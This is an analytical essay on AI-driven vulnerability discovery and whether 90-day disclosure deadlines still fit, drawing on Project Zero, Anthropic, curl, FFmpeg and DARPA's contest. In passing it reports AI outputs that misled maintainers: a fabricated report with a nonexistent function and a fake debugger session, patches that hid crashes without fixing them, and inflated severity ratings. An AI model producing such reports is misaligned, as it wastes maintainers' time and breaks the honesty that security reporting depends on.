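# Should coordinated vulnerability disclosure norms change when AI finds software bugs at scale?

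## What were disclosure rules built for, and what has AI changed?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the custom of telling a software's makers privately about a vulnerability, giving them time to fix it, and only then publishing the details. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading private data or taking control of a machine. Developers discuss ordinary bugs openly, but they keep vulnerabilities private at first because a description that helps a developer write the fix also helps an attacker write the attack.

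For most of the history of coordinated disclosure, vulnerabilities were found by skilled people who worked slowly. AI systems now find them too, in far greater numbers. By November 2026, one AI company, Anthropic, had reported more than 5,000 to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. Whether disclosure norms should change depends partly on what they were meant to achieve and how far the conditions they were designed for still hold.

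### From private report to public notice

Suppose a researcher notices that a program crashes on a malformed image file, and works out that an attacker could use the crash to run code. The researcher sends the project's security contact a description of the flaw, usually with a small file or script that triggers it (a proof of concept). Someone there then does triage, which means checking whether the report is real, whether it concerns security, and how much harm the flaw could do. Companies have paid teams for this, but in an open-source project it often falls to a maintainer, frequently a volunteer, who looks after the code and decides what goes into it. If the report passes triage, the maintainer writes a fix, tests it and releases a new version.

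Most users are still exposed at that point. One project may write an image library ("upstream") that phone makers and Linux distributions build into their own products ("downstream"). In a post announcing a trial of earlier public notices, Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, calls the delay between an upstream fix and its inclusion in downstream products the "upstream patch gap". Once those products include the fix, users must still install the update.

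Publication is meant to come last. The flaw receives a CVE record, a public identifier with a short description, and the finder may release a full technical account. Open-source projects follow this order less reliably, because the fix itself is usually public code. Google Project Zero (2019) regards a public source patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", since attackers study the patches of prominent software and work backwards to the flaw.

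### Why finders set deadlines

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. A vendor who believes that only the finder knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry, and the team's main argument for a deadline is that this belief is often false: attackers find, or buy, many of the same vulnerabilities. (Google Project Zero reserves the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement without deadlines. Others, Anthropic among them, now use it for policies with deadlines too, and that is the sense here.)

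When Project Zero started in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug before it published the details, or less if they shipped a fix sooner. Google (2015) extended this limit to the rest of the company and described it as a middle course between the 45 days allowed by the CERT coordination centre and the 120 allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities. Vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs by then, 85% of them within the limit.

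Google's early rule allowed no extensions. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Google published one Microsoft flaw reportedly two days before the patch was due. In February 2015, Google added a 14-day grace period for any vendor that tells it, before the deadline expires, that a patch will be released on a specific date within those 14 days.

By 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports in time, and the team turned to problems that faster fixes had not solved. Willis (2020) complained that vendors were too often "papering over the cracks" with fixes so narrow that an attacker could get around them by adjusting the exploit. He also noted that a fix protects nobody until users install it. For reports made from January 2020, Project Zero therefore withheld the details for the full 90 days, even if the vendor fixed the bug sooner. This gave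 vendors less reason to rush out a poor patch and gave users more time to update when a fix came early.

The team had hoped vendors would develop patches faster, but Willis (2021) reported no significant shift. Vendors also still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. So in 2021 Project Zero separated the time for developing a patch from the time for users to install it. Under its 90+30 rule, the vendor has 90 days to produce a fix. If it meets that deadline, the details come out 30 days after the fix. For example, a fix on day 47 means publication on day 77 (Google Project Zero, *90+30 policy*). If there is no fix by day 90 and no grace period, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 for flaws that attackers are already using.

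Willis presented 90+30 as a starting point that most vendors could meet and planned to tighten it, probably to 84+28 in 2022, but the policy is still 90+30.

### What the 90 days depend on

Project Zero never set out its premises as a list, but its reasoning leans on four of them.

By July 2025, Google Project Zero had logged only 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day deadline, fewer than 200 a year across all the vendors it studied. Vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of them. Project Zero holds that publishing unfixed flaws does little to help attackers in the short run, partly because there are only "a very small number of unfixed cases".

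A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense only if rediscovery, where a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about, is neither too rare nor too common. Nobody would need a deadline if rediscovery never happened, but if it happened within days, three months of secrecy would mostly keep defenders uninformed. Nobody has measured precisely what rates of rediscovery justify a 90-day limit.

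To fix a bug, a person has to trace the root cause, look for variants of the same mistake, and check that the repair breaks nothing else. The 90-day disclosure deadline is an estimate of how long a competent organisation needs to do this.

Attackers also need time after a fix is released. Project Zero concedes that attackers quickly reconstruct a flaw from its patch. But a typical report describes only one link in a chain of exploits, and building the rest was expensive and required skilled people. The extra 30 days are useful only if many attackers take longer than that to build a working attack.

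### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's own AI bug finder, Big Sleep, gave an early reason to question the premise about rediscovery. Big Sleep is an agent, a program in which a large language model pursues a task over many steps, that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. It grew out of work by Project Zero and Google DeepMind on vulnerability research assisted by language models, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. In November 2024 Google announced its first real find, an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs.

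The better-known find, again in SQLite, came in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) described CVE-2025-6965 as a memory corruption flaw in every version before 3.50.2. An attacker who could insert their own database commands could make the program read past the end of an array. Google's threat analysts had intelligence pointing towards an attack in preparation, and Big Sleep used it to locate the flaw. Google's *A summer of security* said the vulnerability "was known only to threat actors". If so, the attackers found it before Big Sleep did, which is the situation that deadlines exist for. Outsiders cannot check this account. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that Google declined to explain how it had foiled the attack. Google also called the flaw critical, but the flaw's published severity score of 7.2 out of 10 falls in the "high"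 band.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest, offers firmer numbers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, most of them modelled on historical ones. The judges therefore knew which planted flaws were there to be found, but the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted.

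In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied patches for 11. A project's own maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel, another small instance of rediscovery. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by finalists and organisers, later put the real finds at 25, in 10 projects, with patches for 12.

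The planted flaws needed no disclosure, but the organisers relied on people to disclose the real ones. A security firm, Ada Logics, first reproduced and confirmed the bugs so that maintainers would receive only proven ones. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that worked on the contest, counted 27 confirmed issues. Ada Logics, the contest organiser Kudu Dynamics and the nonprofit OSTIF then contacted each project privately, with a demonstration of the flaw and advice on fixing it. They kept the details secret until a fix was out or a standard 90 days had passed. The systems had found these flaws in six days, but the disclosures were still going on when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026.

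With the technology of 2025, the systems could only partly spare maintainers the work of fixing flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two AI coding agents and collected the patches that passed every automatic check. Experts judged 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing the underlying defect, and others changed what the program did. The more accurate contest systems had an error rate of 16% to 21%, but maintainers would still have to read every patch to find the wrong ones, so the patches would save them little work. Meanwhile, the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

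### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's programme is on another scale. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release for fear of misuse, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also turned the model on open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals for that work. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November, covering about a year of discoveries by Mythos Preview and its other Claude models:

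| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 37% of reports |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 63% of reports |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
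| Patched upstream | 629 | 12% of reports |

The 5,087 reports reached maintainers by two routes. Six outside firms reproduce findings, rate their severity and write reports for the ones they confirm; 1,862 reports came this way. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. The 5,087 reports are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. Many confirmed bugs have not yet been reported because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

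In the 94.2% figure, "valid" means that a firm judged the bug real. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because they sit in code that an attacker cannot normally reach. Valid bugs are also not always serious. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The 94.2% also covers only the findings that firms have reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to the severe ones, so nobody knows whether the rate would hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has examined.

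Outsiders have been sceptical of these figures. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. That objection is only partly fair, since the custom is meant to keep details private until there is a fix, and Anthropic does publish them once a disclosure period closes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, reviewed what Anthropic had published by late summer. He found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 marked as fixed in the accompanying public ledger. Where both Claude and a maintainer had rated the same flaw, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity bands, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. He also found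 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic's report arrived, which a finder should expect to happen more often if it holds a backlog of unreported flaws.

The number of patches is a more reliable measure than the number of valid findings because it records what maintainers did. But it lags behind the number of reports, many of which are recent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list, listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches (6% of reports) as of 22 May. Anthropic said at the time that the figure was low partly because it was early, and that it expected many more patches soon. It also admitted that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers had released without an advisory, and that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". A serious bug took two weeks on average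 to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Since then, the share of flaws patched has doubled to 12%, while the number of reported flaws with no known patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Delay cannot account for all of that. A 90-day deadline for flaws reported by 22 May would have expired by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, some 970 of the early reports, about 60%, would still have had no known fix after more than five months. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some fixes went unrecorded and some reports were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The comparison with Project Zero is also rough, since Project Zero's researchers check their own finds, while most of Anthropic's early reports had gone out without the outside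 review. Still, Project Zero could defend publishing unfixed flaws on day 90 because it had done so only 95 times in eleven years. A finder that followed the same rule at Anthropic's rate could have to publish several hundred unfixed flaws from a single spring.

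## Can maintainers cope with the reports, and what do finders owe them?

Someone has to check each report in Anthropic's backlog and, if it is right, fix the code. The fullest public record of that work comes from curl, a tool and code library for transferring data. It has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its development, has published figures on its vulnerability reports throughout. No company owns curl, but support contracts let some of its developers work on it full time.

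### How curl's reports changed

From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, through the platform HackerOne. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to as much as $10,000 for a critical one. About one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. One report from May 2025 described a new attack on curl's handling of the HTTP/3 web protocol and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

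Stenberg tried several ways to keep such reports out. Making reporters declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He suspected that people were sending the reports for the money, so curl stopped paying for them on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". By his count in The Stack, the bounty had produced about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

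It is hard to tell what effect closing the bounty had, because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Reports fell substantially in February, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, could not say whether the end of payments or the change of platform was responsible. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish reports marked as invalid. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

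The reports that followed were mostly accurate. By 22 April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, as high as before AI. Almost all the reports still involved AI. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". If the volume doubled while the confirmed share rose from 3–5% to 15–16%, curl was confirming roughly six to ten times as many vulnerabilities as at the low point.

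The volume of reports kept rising. In late May, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. curl fixed 8 vulnerabilities in its April release and 18 in its June release, going by the running totals in its release notes. In early October, Stenberg (2026) wrote that another 22 were waiting for the next release, including the first that curl had rated high severity since 2023. Later that month, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described spending most of a week sorting through them.

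### Why an accurate report can take longer

Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones, which a maintainer can close on finding that the function does not exist or the crash does not happen. For an accurate report, someone on curl's security team has to triage it, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and keep in touch with the reporter. This takes hours to days per report, according to the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

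AI makes part of handling reports easier, because they now often include a working proof of concept, which used to be hard to produce. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. Different people run the same tools on the same code, so maintainers receive detailed duplicates. For much of 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs, which somebody first had to examine as possible vulnerabilities.

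The finder's costs can be tiny by comparison. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000 in total, before any fixes.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains why he doesn't ignore the reports, as people who object to AI often tell him to. He says the reports are now typically correct, and that a real vulnerability endangers users however it was found. He accepts that no law obliges an open-source project to fix its flaws, but some of curl's developers sell support that includes secure releases, so they have a contractual duty as well as a reputation to protect.

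That is a good argument against refusing reports because AI helped write them, but it doesn't settle how quickly maintainers must respond. In May, Stenberg wrote that he might soon have to cut his hours and was worried about his teammates. curl then took no vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work, and Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had been warned that curl, which issues its own CVE records, must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. Several other projects also took breaks.

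### The 45 reports from OSS Scanner

In late October 2026 curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic. It scans open-source projects and sends model-written reports, which no person has reviewed, to projects that opt in, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, explained. On 5 November curl received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The email listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts on the 45:

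| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. That is close to the 94.2% validity rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers many projects and skews towards severe findings. But by curl's standards, only one finding in nine was a vulnerability. A high validity rate is therefore a poor guide to how many security fixes a maintainer should expect.

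The model rated nearly everything here as low severity, so it did not show the inflation that Garrity found in Anthropic's published flaws. Most of its errors were in judging whether a bug was a vulnerability at all, which Stenberg says human reporters also struggle to do.

Part of the gap comes from curl's own rules. The project had been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now classes far-fetched ones as ordinary bugs. It might have confirmed more of the 45 under its rules a year earlier, though nobody has worked out how many. curl's code is also among the most heavily audited, so its remaining flaws may be unusually minor. A less tested project could receive reports of more serious flaws.

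Some of the patches supplied with the findings were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. As of 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open, and the team had not yet analysed the 23 findings that Anthropic had called ordinary bugs. Stenberg acknowledged that other people with similar tools would probably have reported the same flaws, but he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

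### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

curl had asked for its reports and could stop them. FFmpeg, a collection of software for decoding and converting audio and video, had made no such request of Google's Big Sleep. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use FFmpeg, and volunteers write almost all of it.

FFmpeg was already under strain. In August 2025, FFmpeg developer Niedermayer (2025, *fuzzer and security issues*) counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, and 17 open vulnerabilities. Niedermayer added that fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep were also arriving, and that the stream of security issues was one reason the next release was delayed.

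*DevSecConflict* (Paxton-Fear, 2025), an analysis sponsored by the security company Semgrep, reports that Big Sleep found 13 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. The argument was about one of them, a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker can sometimes exploit that to run code. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw was in the decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format from 1990s games, and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*.

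FFmpeg's developers patched the flaw, then publicly called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the results. Google had sent a detailed report with its standard 90-day deadline, but no patch. FFmpeg's developers wanted finders to send patches. When researchers said they lacked the expertise, the developers replied that researchers could learn, as the hobbyist who wrote the decoder had. The developers also wanted money from the companies that depend on the project.

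Security researchers replied that the flaw existed whether or not Google looked for it. Maintainers could choose not to fix it, they said, but users deserved to know so they could decide whether to keep using the software. According to Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, argued that publishing vulnerability information serves the public even if it temporarily adds to maintainers' work. Obscurity also offers less protection than it seems to, because FFmpeg can choose a decoder by inspecting the file. A victim doesn't need to own the game, and opening a malicious file may be enough if that copy of FFmpeg includes the decoder.

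The researchers' reply justifies telling FFmpeg about the flaw, and eventually telling users, but it does not show that volunteers owe anyone a fix within 90 days or that Google should leave the repair to them. FFmpeg's complaint is much stronger against Google than it would be against a lone researcher who found the same flaw, because Google relies on the software and employs engineers who could help fix the flaw.

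Google has since moved towards FFmpeg's position, though it does not mention the dispute in its announcements and had begun some of the work earlier. In early October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was already using CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities, to write patches for open-source libraries, which human researchers reviewed before submission. In March 2026, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft/GitHub and OpenAI pledged a combined $12.5 million for open-source security (Kotsovinos and Flynn 2026, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*).

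The most direct response to the demand for patches came on 29 July 2026, when Google began attaching CodeMender's fixes to eligible OSS-Fuzz reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that CodeMender tests each patch and that, for now, Google engineers review it. They acknowledge that many AI-generated patches have been more trouble for maintainers than they were worth, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. That could exclude FFmpeg, which Paxton-Fear (2025) listed among the projects that refuse such code. But FFmpeg may have softened its position, since it thanked Claude Mythos in April 2026 for a fix to a 16-year-old bug (Cubbins, 2026).

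### Other projects and the bounty platforms

When Stenberg asked other developers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, said they were seeing the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and developers with nothing to complain about had less reason to answer.

Small projects can handle far fewer reports than projects with paid engineers. Jacobs reported that Nick Wellnhofer stepped down as maintainer of libxml2, a library in nearly every operating system and browser, citing the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay. By contrast, according to Stenberg's slides, Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities in spring 2026 and Chrome fixed 127, up from 30.

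Bug bounties were designed for a time when finding flaws was the hard part. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to supporting fixes. It paused new submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, had relied on that money and ended its own rewards, but it still accepts reports through HackerOne.

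HackerOne has not banned AI from its platform. XBOW, a company with an autonomous bug-finding tool, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025. Its staff reviewed the findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival platform, reportedly more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, most of them unusable. Google stopped accepting AI reports that month, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

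HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programmes have ways to limit AI-written reports without ending payment. He conceded that open-source projects may find these methods harder to use, because such projects are open to everyone and short of resources.

### Which remedies help with which problem

Ending payment for reports removes one reason to send false ones. It may have helped curl in February, but accurate reports still reached record levels in the following months. People also send bad reports for reasons other than money. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in them at a project that had never paid for reports.

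Reputation limits also work mainly against false reports. Stenberg has asked for reporting systems that can restrict new accounts and factor in a person's behaviour towards other projects. This would screen out strangers who send nonsense, but a finder with an excellent record can still send 45 reports in one email. A cap on the number of reports would slow down accurate reporters too. curl already limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Applying the same rule to vulnerability reports would reduce maintainers' workload, but it would leave known flaws unreported for longer. Some AI developers have instead promised to pace their reports.

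Projects can also demand proof. FFmpeg's security page asks for an easy-to-use test case (Niedermayer, 2026, *web/security*). A maintainer who ran a test case for the invented HTTP/3 attack would have seen nothing happen. But now that AI can easily produce working test cases, the requirement does little to reduce the number of true reports. The maintainer also still has to decide whether a reproducible crash is a security problem, which OSS Scanner and curl disagreed about. A finder could save maintainers more time by checking this before sending the report, and by opening it with a short summary written by a person, as Stenberg asks.

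Supplied patches help when the reported bug is real, though less than FFmpeg's complaint might suggest. At curl, assessing reports takes most of the time, and a patch does not remove that work. Maintainers also still have to review the patch, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. Patches are probably most useful when the finder's engineers have reviewed them first, and when the project has nobody available to write its own.

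Funding can pay for more people to do all this work, but the sums so far are small. If the $12.5 million pledged in March were divided among the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone had sent reports by November, each would get about $18,000, far less than a developer's annual salary. In May, Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project could hire more developers. During the July break, curl supported only paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

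## Should the 90-day deadline be shorter, longer or unchanged?

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both decided that 90 days was too long. Project Zero ended its 90+30 rule on 13 November. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team now publishes every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. That period is 90 days for now, but falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's policy, dated September 2025, sets no deadline.

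Those who want shorter deadlines argue that other people now find the same flaws sooner, that attackers turn a released fix into an attack sooner, and that AI helps developers write fixes. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Faster attacks also make it more dangerous to publish an unfixed flaw.

### How often others find the same flaw

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. Silvanovich gives no rediscovery rate either, but she says Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and other people with similar tools are presumably seeing a similar increase.

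In May 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, described reporting a critical flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop without paying. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asked how many others had found it and not reported it.

This was only one flaw, though, and an easy one to exploit. Far fewer people might find an obscure mistake in a video decoder. The other evidence of rediscovery, such as curl's duplicate reports and the 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, also comes from people who were trying to get flaws fixed. Nobody has measured the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw while it is still secret.

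Whether a shorter deadline protects more users depends partly on that chance. Suppose a vendor would normally fix a flaw on day 90, and let *r* be the chance that an attacker finds it in any 30-day period. Under a 90-day deadline, the flaw stays unknown to attackers until the fix with probability (1 − *r*)³. If a 30-day deadline makes the vendor fix it by day 30, that probability rises to 1 − *r*. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes the flaw and the probability drops to zero. The shorter deadline therefore protects more users only if the share of such flaws that vendors fix within 30 days exceeds (1 − *r*)².

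If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw each month, vendors would have to meet the new deadline for more than 81% of these flaws. If the monthly chance is 50%, that threshold falls to 25%. The monthly chances are invented, and the calculation leaves out some benefits of publication, such as letting users switch off a vulnerable feature. But it shows that the case for a short deadline is stronger when attackers are more likely to find the same flaws and when more vendors can meet the deadline.

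### How quickly attackers can use a fix

Anand also tested how long it takes to turn a fix into an attack. After the web framework React released several security patches, he used a language model to study the changes and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced engineers used to need days for this. His exploit could only make a test application unavailable, and a more complex attack would probably take longer.

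Silvanovich goes further, calling zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Project Zero has therefore stopped waiting 30 days after a fix to publish details, a delay she says can create a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days, down from 45, so that downstream users can install the patch before full details come out. The wait helps only against attackers who cannot build an exploit from the patch alone, and AI is making that group smaller.

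Hyunwoo Kim found a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, known as Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. In May 2026 he agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions, under which everyone who knew about the flaws would keep them secret while the distributions prepared updates. An outsider published details within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

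The Decoder attributes the embargo's collapse to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But Kim's patches were already public, and by another account the outsider recognised what they were for. If so, the case is evidence of how quickly people can interpret a fix, and only weak evidence about rediscovery. A shorter deadline would not have helped under either account, because the embargo collapsed about eight days after Kim's first report. Keeping the patches private until the distributions were ready to ship them might have helped.

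Faster exploitation also weakens Project Zero's (2019) case for publishing unfixed flaws, which relied on attackers needing substantial further work to build an attack. If AI can do much of that work, publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers more than it used to. Iranian attackers were exploiting Copy Fail, another Linux flaw, within days of its publication in late April. Silvanovich accepts part of this objection. Vendors warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still improving their processes, and the team chose to shorten it in stages.

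### Do shorter deadlines produce faster fixes?

AI should speed up some fixes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message from Jeremy Stanley, who described projects under a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports, but also maintainers using AI tools to develop the fixes. Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports when it can. But writing the patch is only part of the job, as curl's experience and DARPA's contest showed.

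Some older evidence suggests that vendors respond to deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative cut its limit from 180 days to 120 after studying nine years of its own data. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* quotes the initiative's manager, Brian Gorenc, as saying that vendors had quickly adapted by producing patches faster. Microsoft replied that faster is not always better. Project Zero has reported that one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero's 2020 rules had no such effect, but they left the deadline at 90 days.

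Vendors raised two further objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said a strict deadline could lead them to fix flaws with a deadline before more serious flaws without one, and that vendors who see no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors already put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. It hopes that vendors will go back to prioritising by impact once more finders set deadlines, but a finder with thousands of reports could leave a vendor unable to prioritise anything.

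### Fix times in Project Zero's tracker

Project Zero keeps a public list of its reports, which shows how fast vendors worked under the old deadline. The version of 3 November 2026 covers 107 reports made that year:

| Status on 3 November 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed within 30 days | 19 |
| Fixed in 31–45 days | 10 |
| Fixed in 46–60 days | 7 |
| Fixed in 61–90 days | 18 |
| Fixed after more than 90 days | 3 |
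| Unfixed and past the deadline | 6 |
| Still open, within the deadline | 44 |

(Project Zero lists reports that vendors declined to fix together with the fixed ones, so a few of the 57 "fixed" reports may have no fix.)

Vendors fixed a third of those 57 within 30 days. That share overstates how quickly vendors fix bugs, because it leaves out the reports that were still open, half of which were already more than 30 days old. Of the 84 reports made at least 30 days before the list was updated, vendors fixed 18 (21%) within 30 days. Of the 74 made at least 60 days before, they fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days.

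These figures don't predict how vendors would behave under a shorter deadline. Vendors plan around the deadline they have, and some of the 18 fixes that arrived between days 61 and 90 could probably have come sooner. Many vendors also ship fixes in batches. Apple's eight fixes of 26 October took between 46 and 62 days, depending mostly on when Project Zero sent each report. To meet a 30-day deadline, a vendor with one scheduled release a month would have to get almost every fix into the next release or ship more often.

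The slowest fixes came from companies that make phones or phone chips. Samsung, the graphics chip designer Imagination, and Google's Pixel team account for 16 of the 57 fixed reports, and each of the 16 took at least 36 days to fix. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's Pixel phones or Android, and two of those had been open since 17 March. Google's product teams therefore often miss the limit that Google's researchers are about to impose.

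Open-source projects did much better. The Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif accounted for ten of the fixed reports, and fixed each within 31 days. FreeType fixed each of its four within four days. Project Zero sent these projects only a handful of carefully checked reports, which may explain why maintainers have patched only a low share of Anthropic's reports but fixed these quickly. For a project that receives a few good reports, 30 days may be enough. Project Zero doesn't record which flaws AI helped to find, so its tracker can't be used to tell whether those take longer to fix.

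### Flaws that need more time

Some flaws take longer than 90 days however hard the vendor works. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadlines for only 10 of 2,103 reports, but those included Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that it kept private for 216 days. Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos phone modems took between 136 and 174 days. Silvanovich says the team will still make such exceptions on rare occasions, but she urges hardware makers to plan for sudden disclosure because an attacker might find the flaw first.

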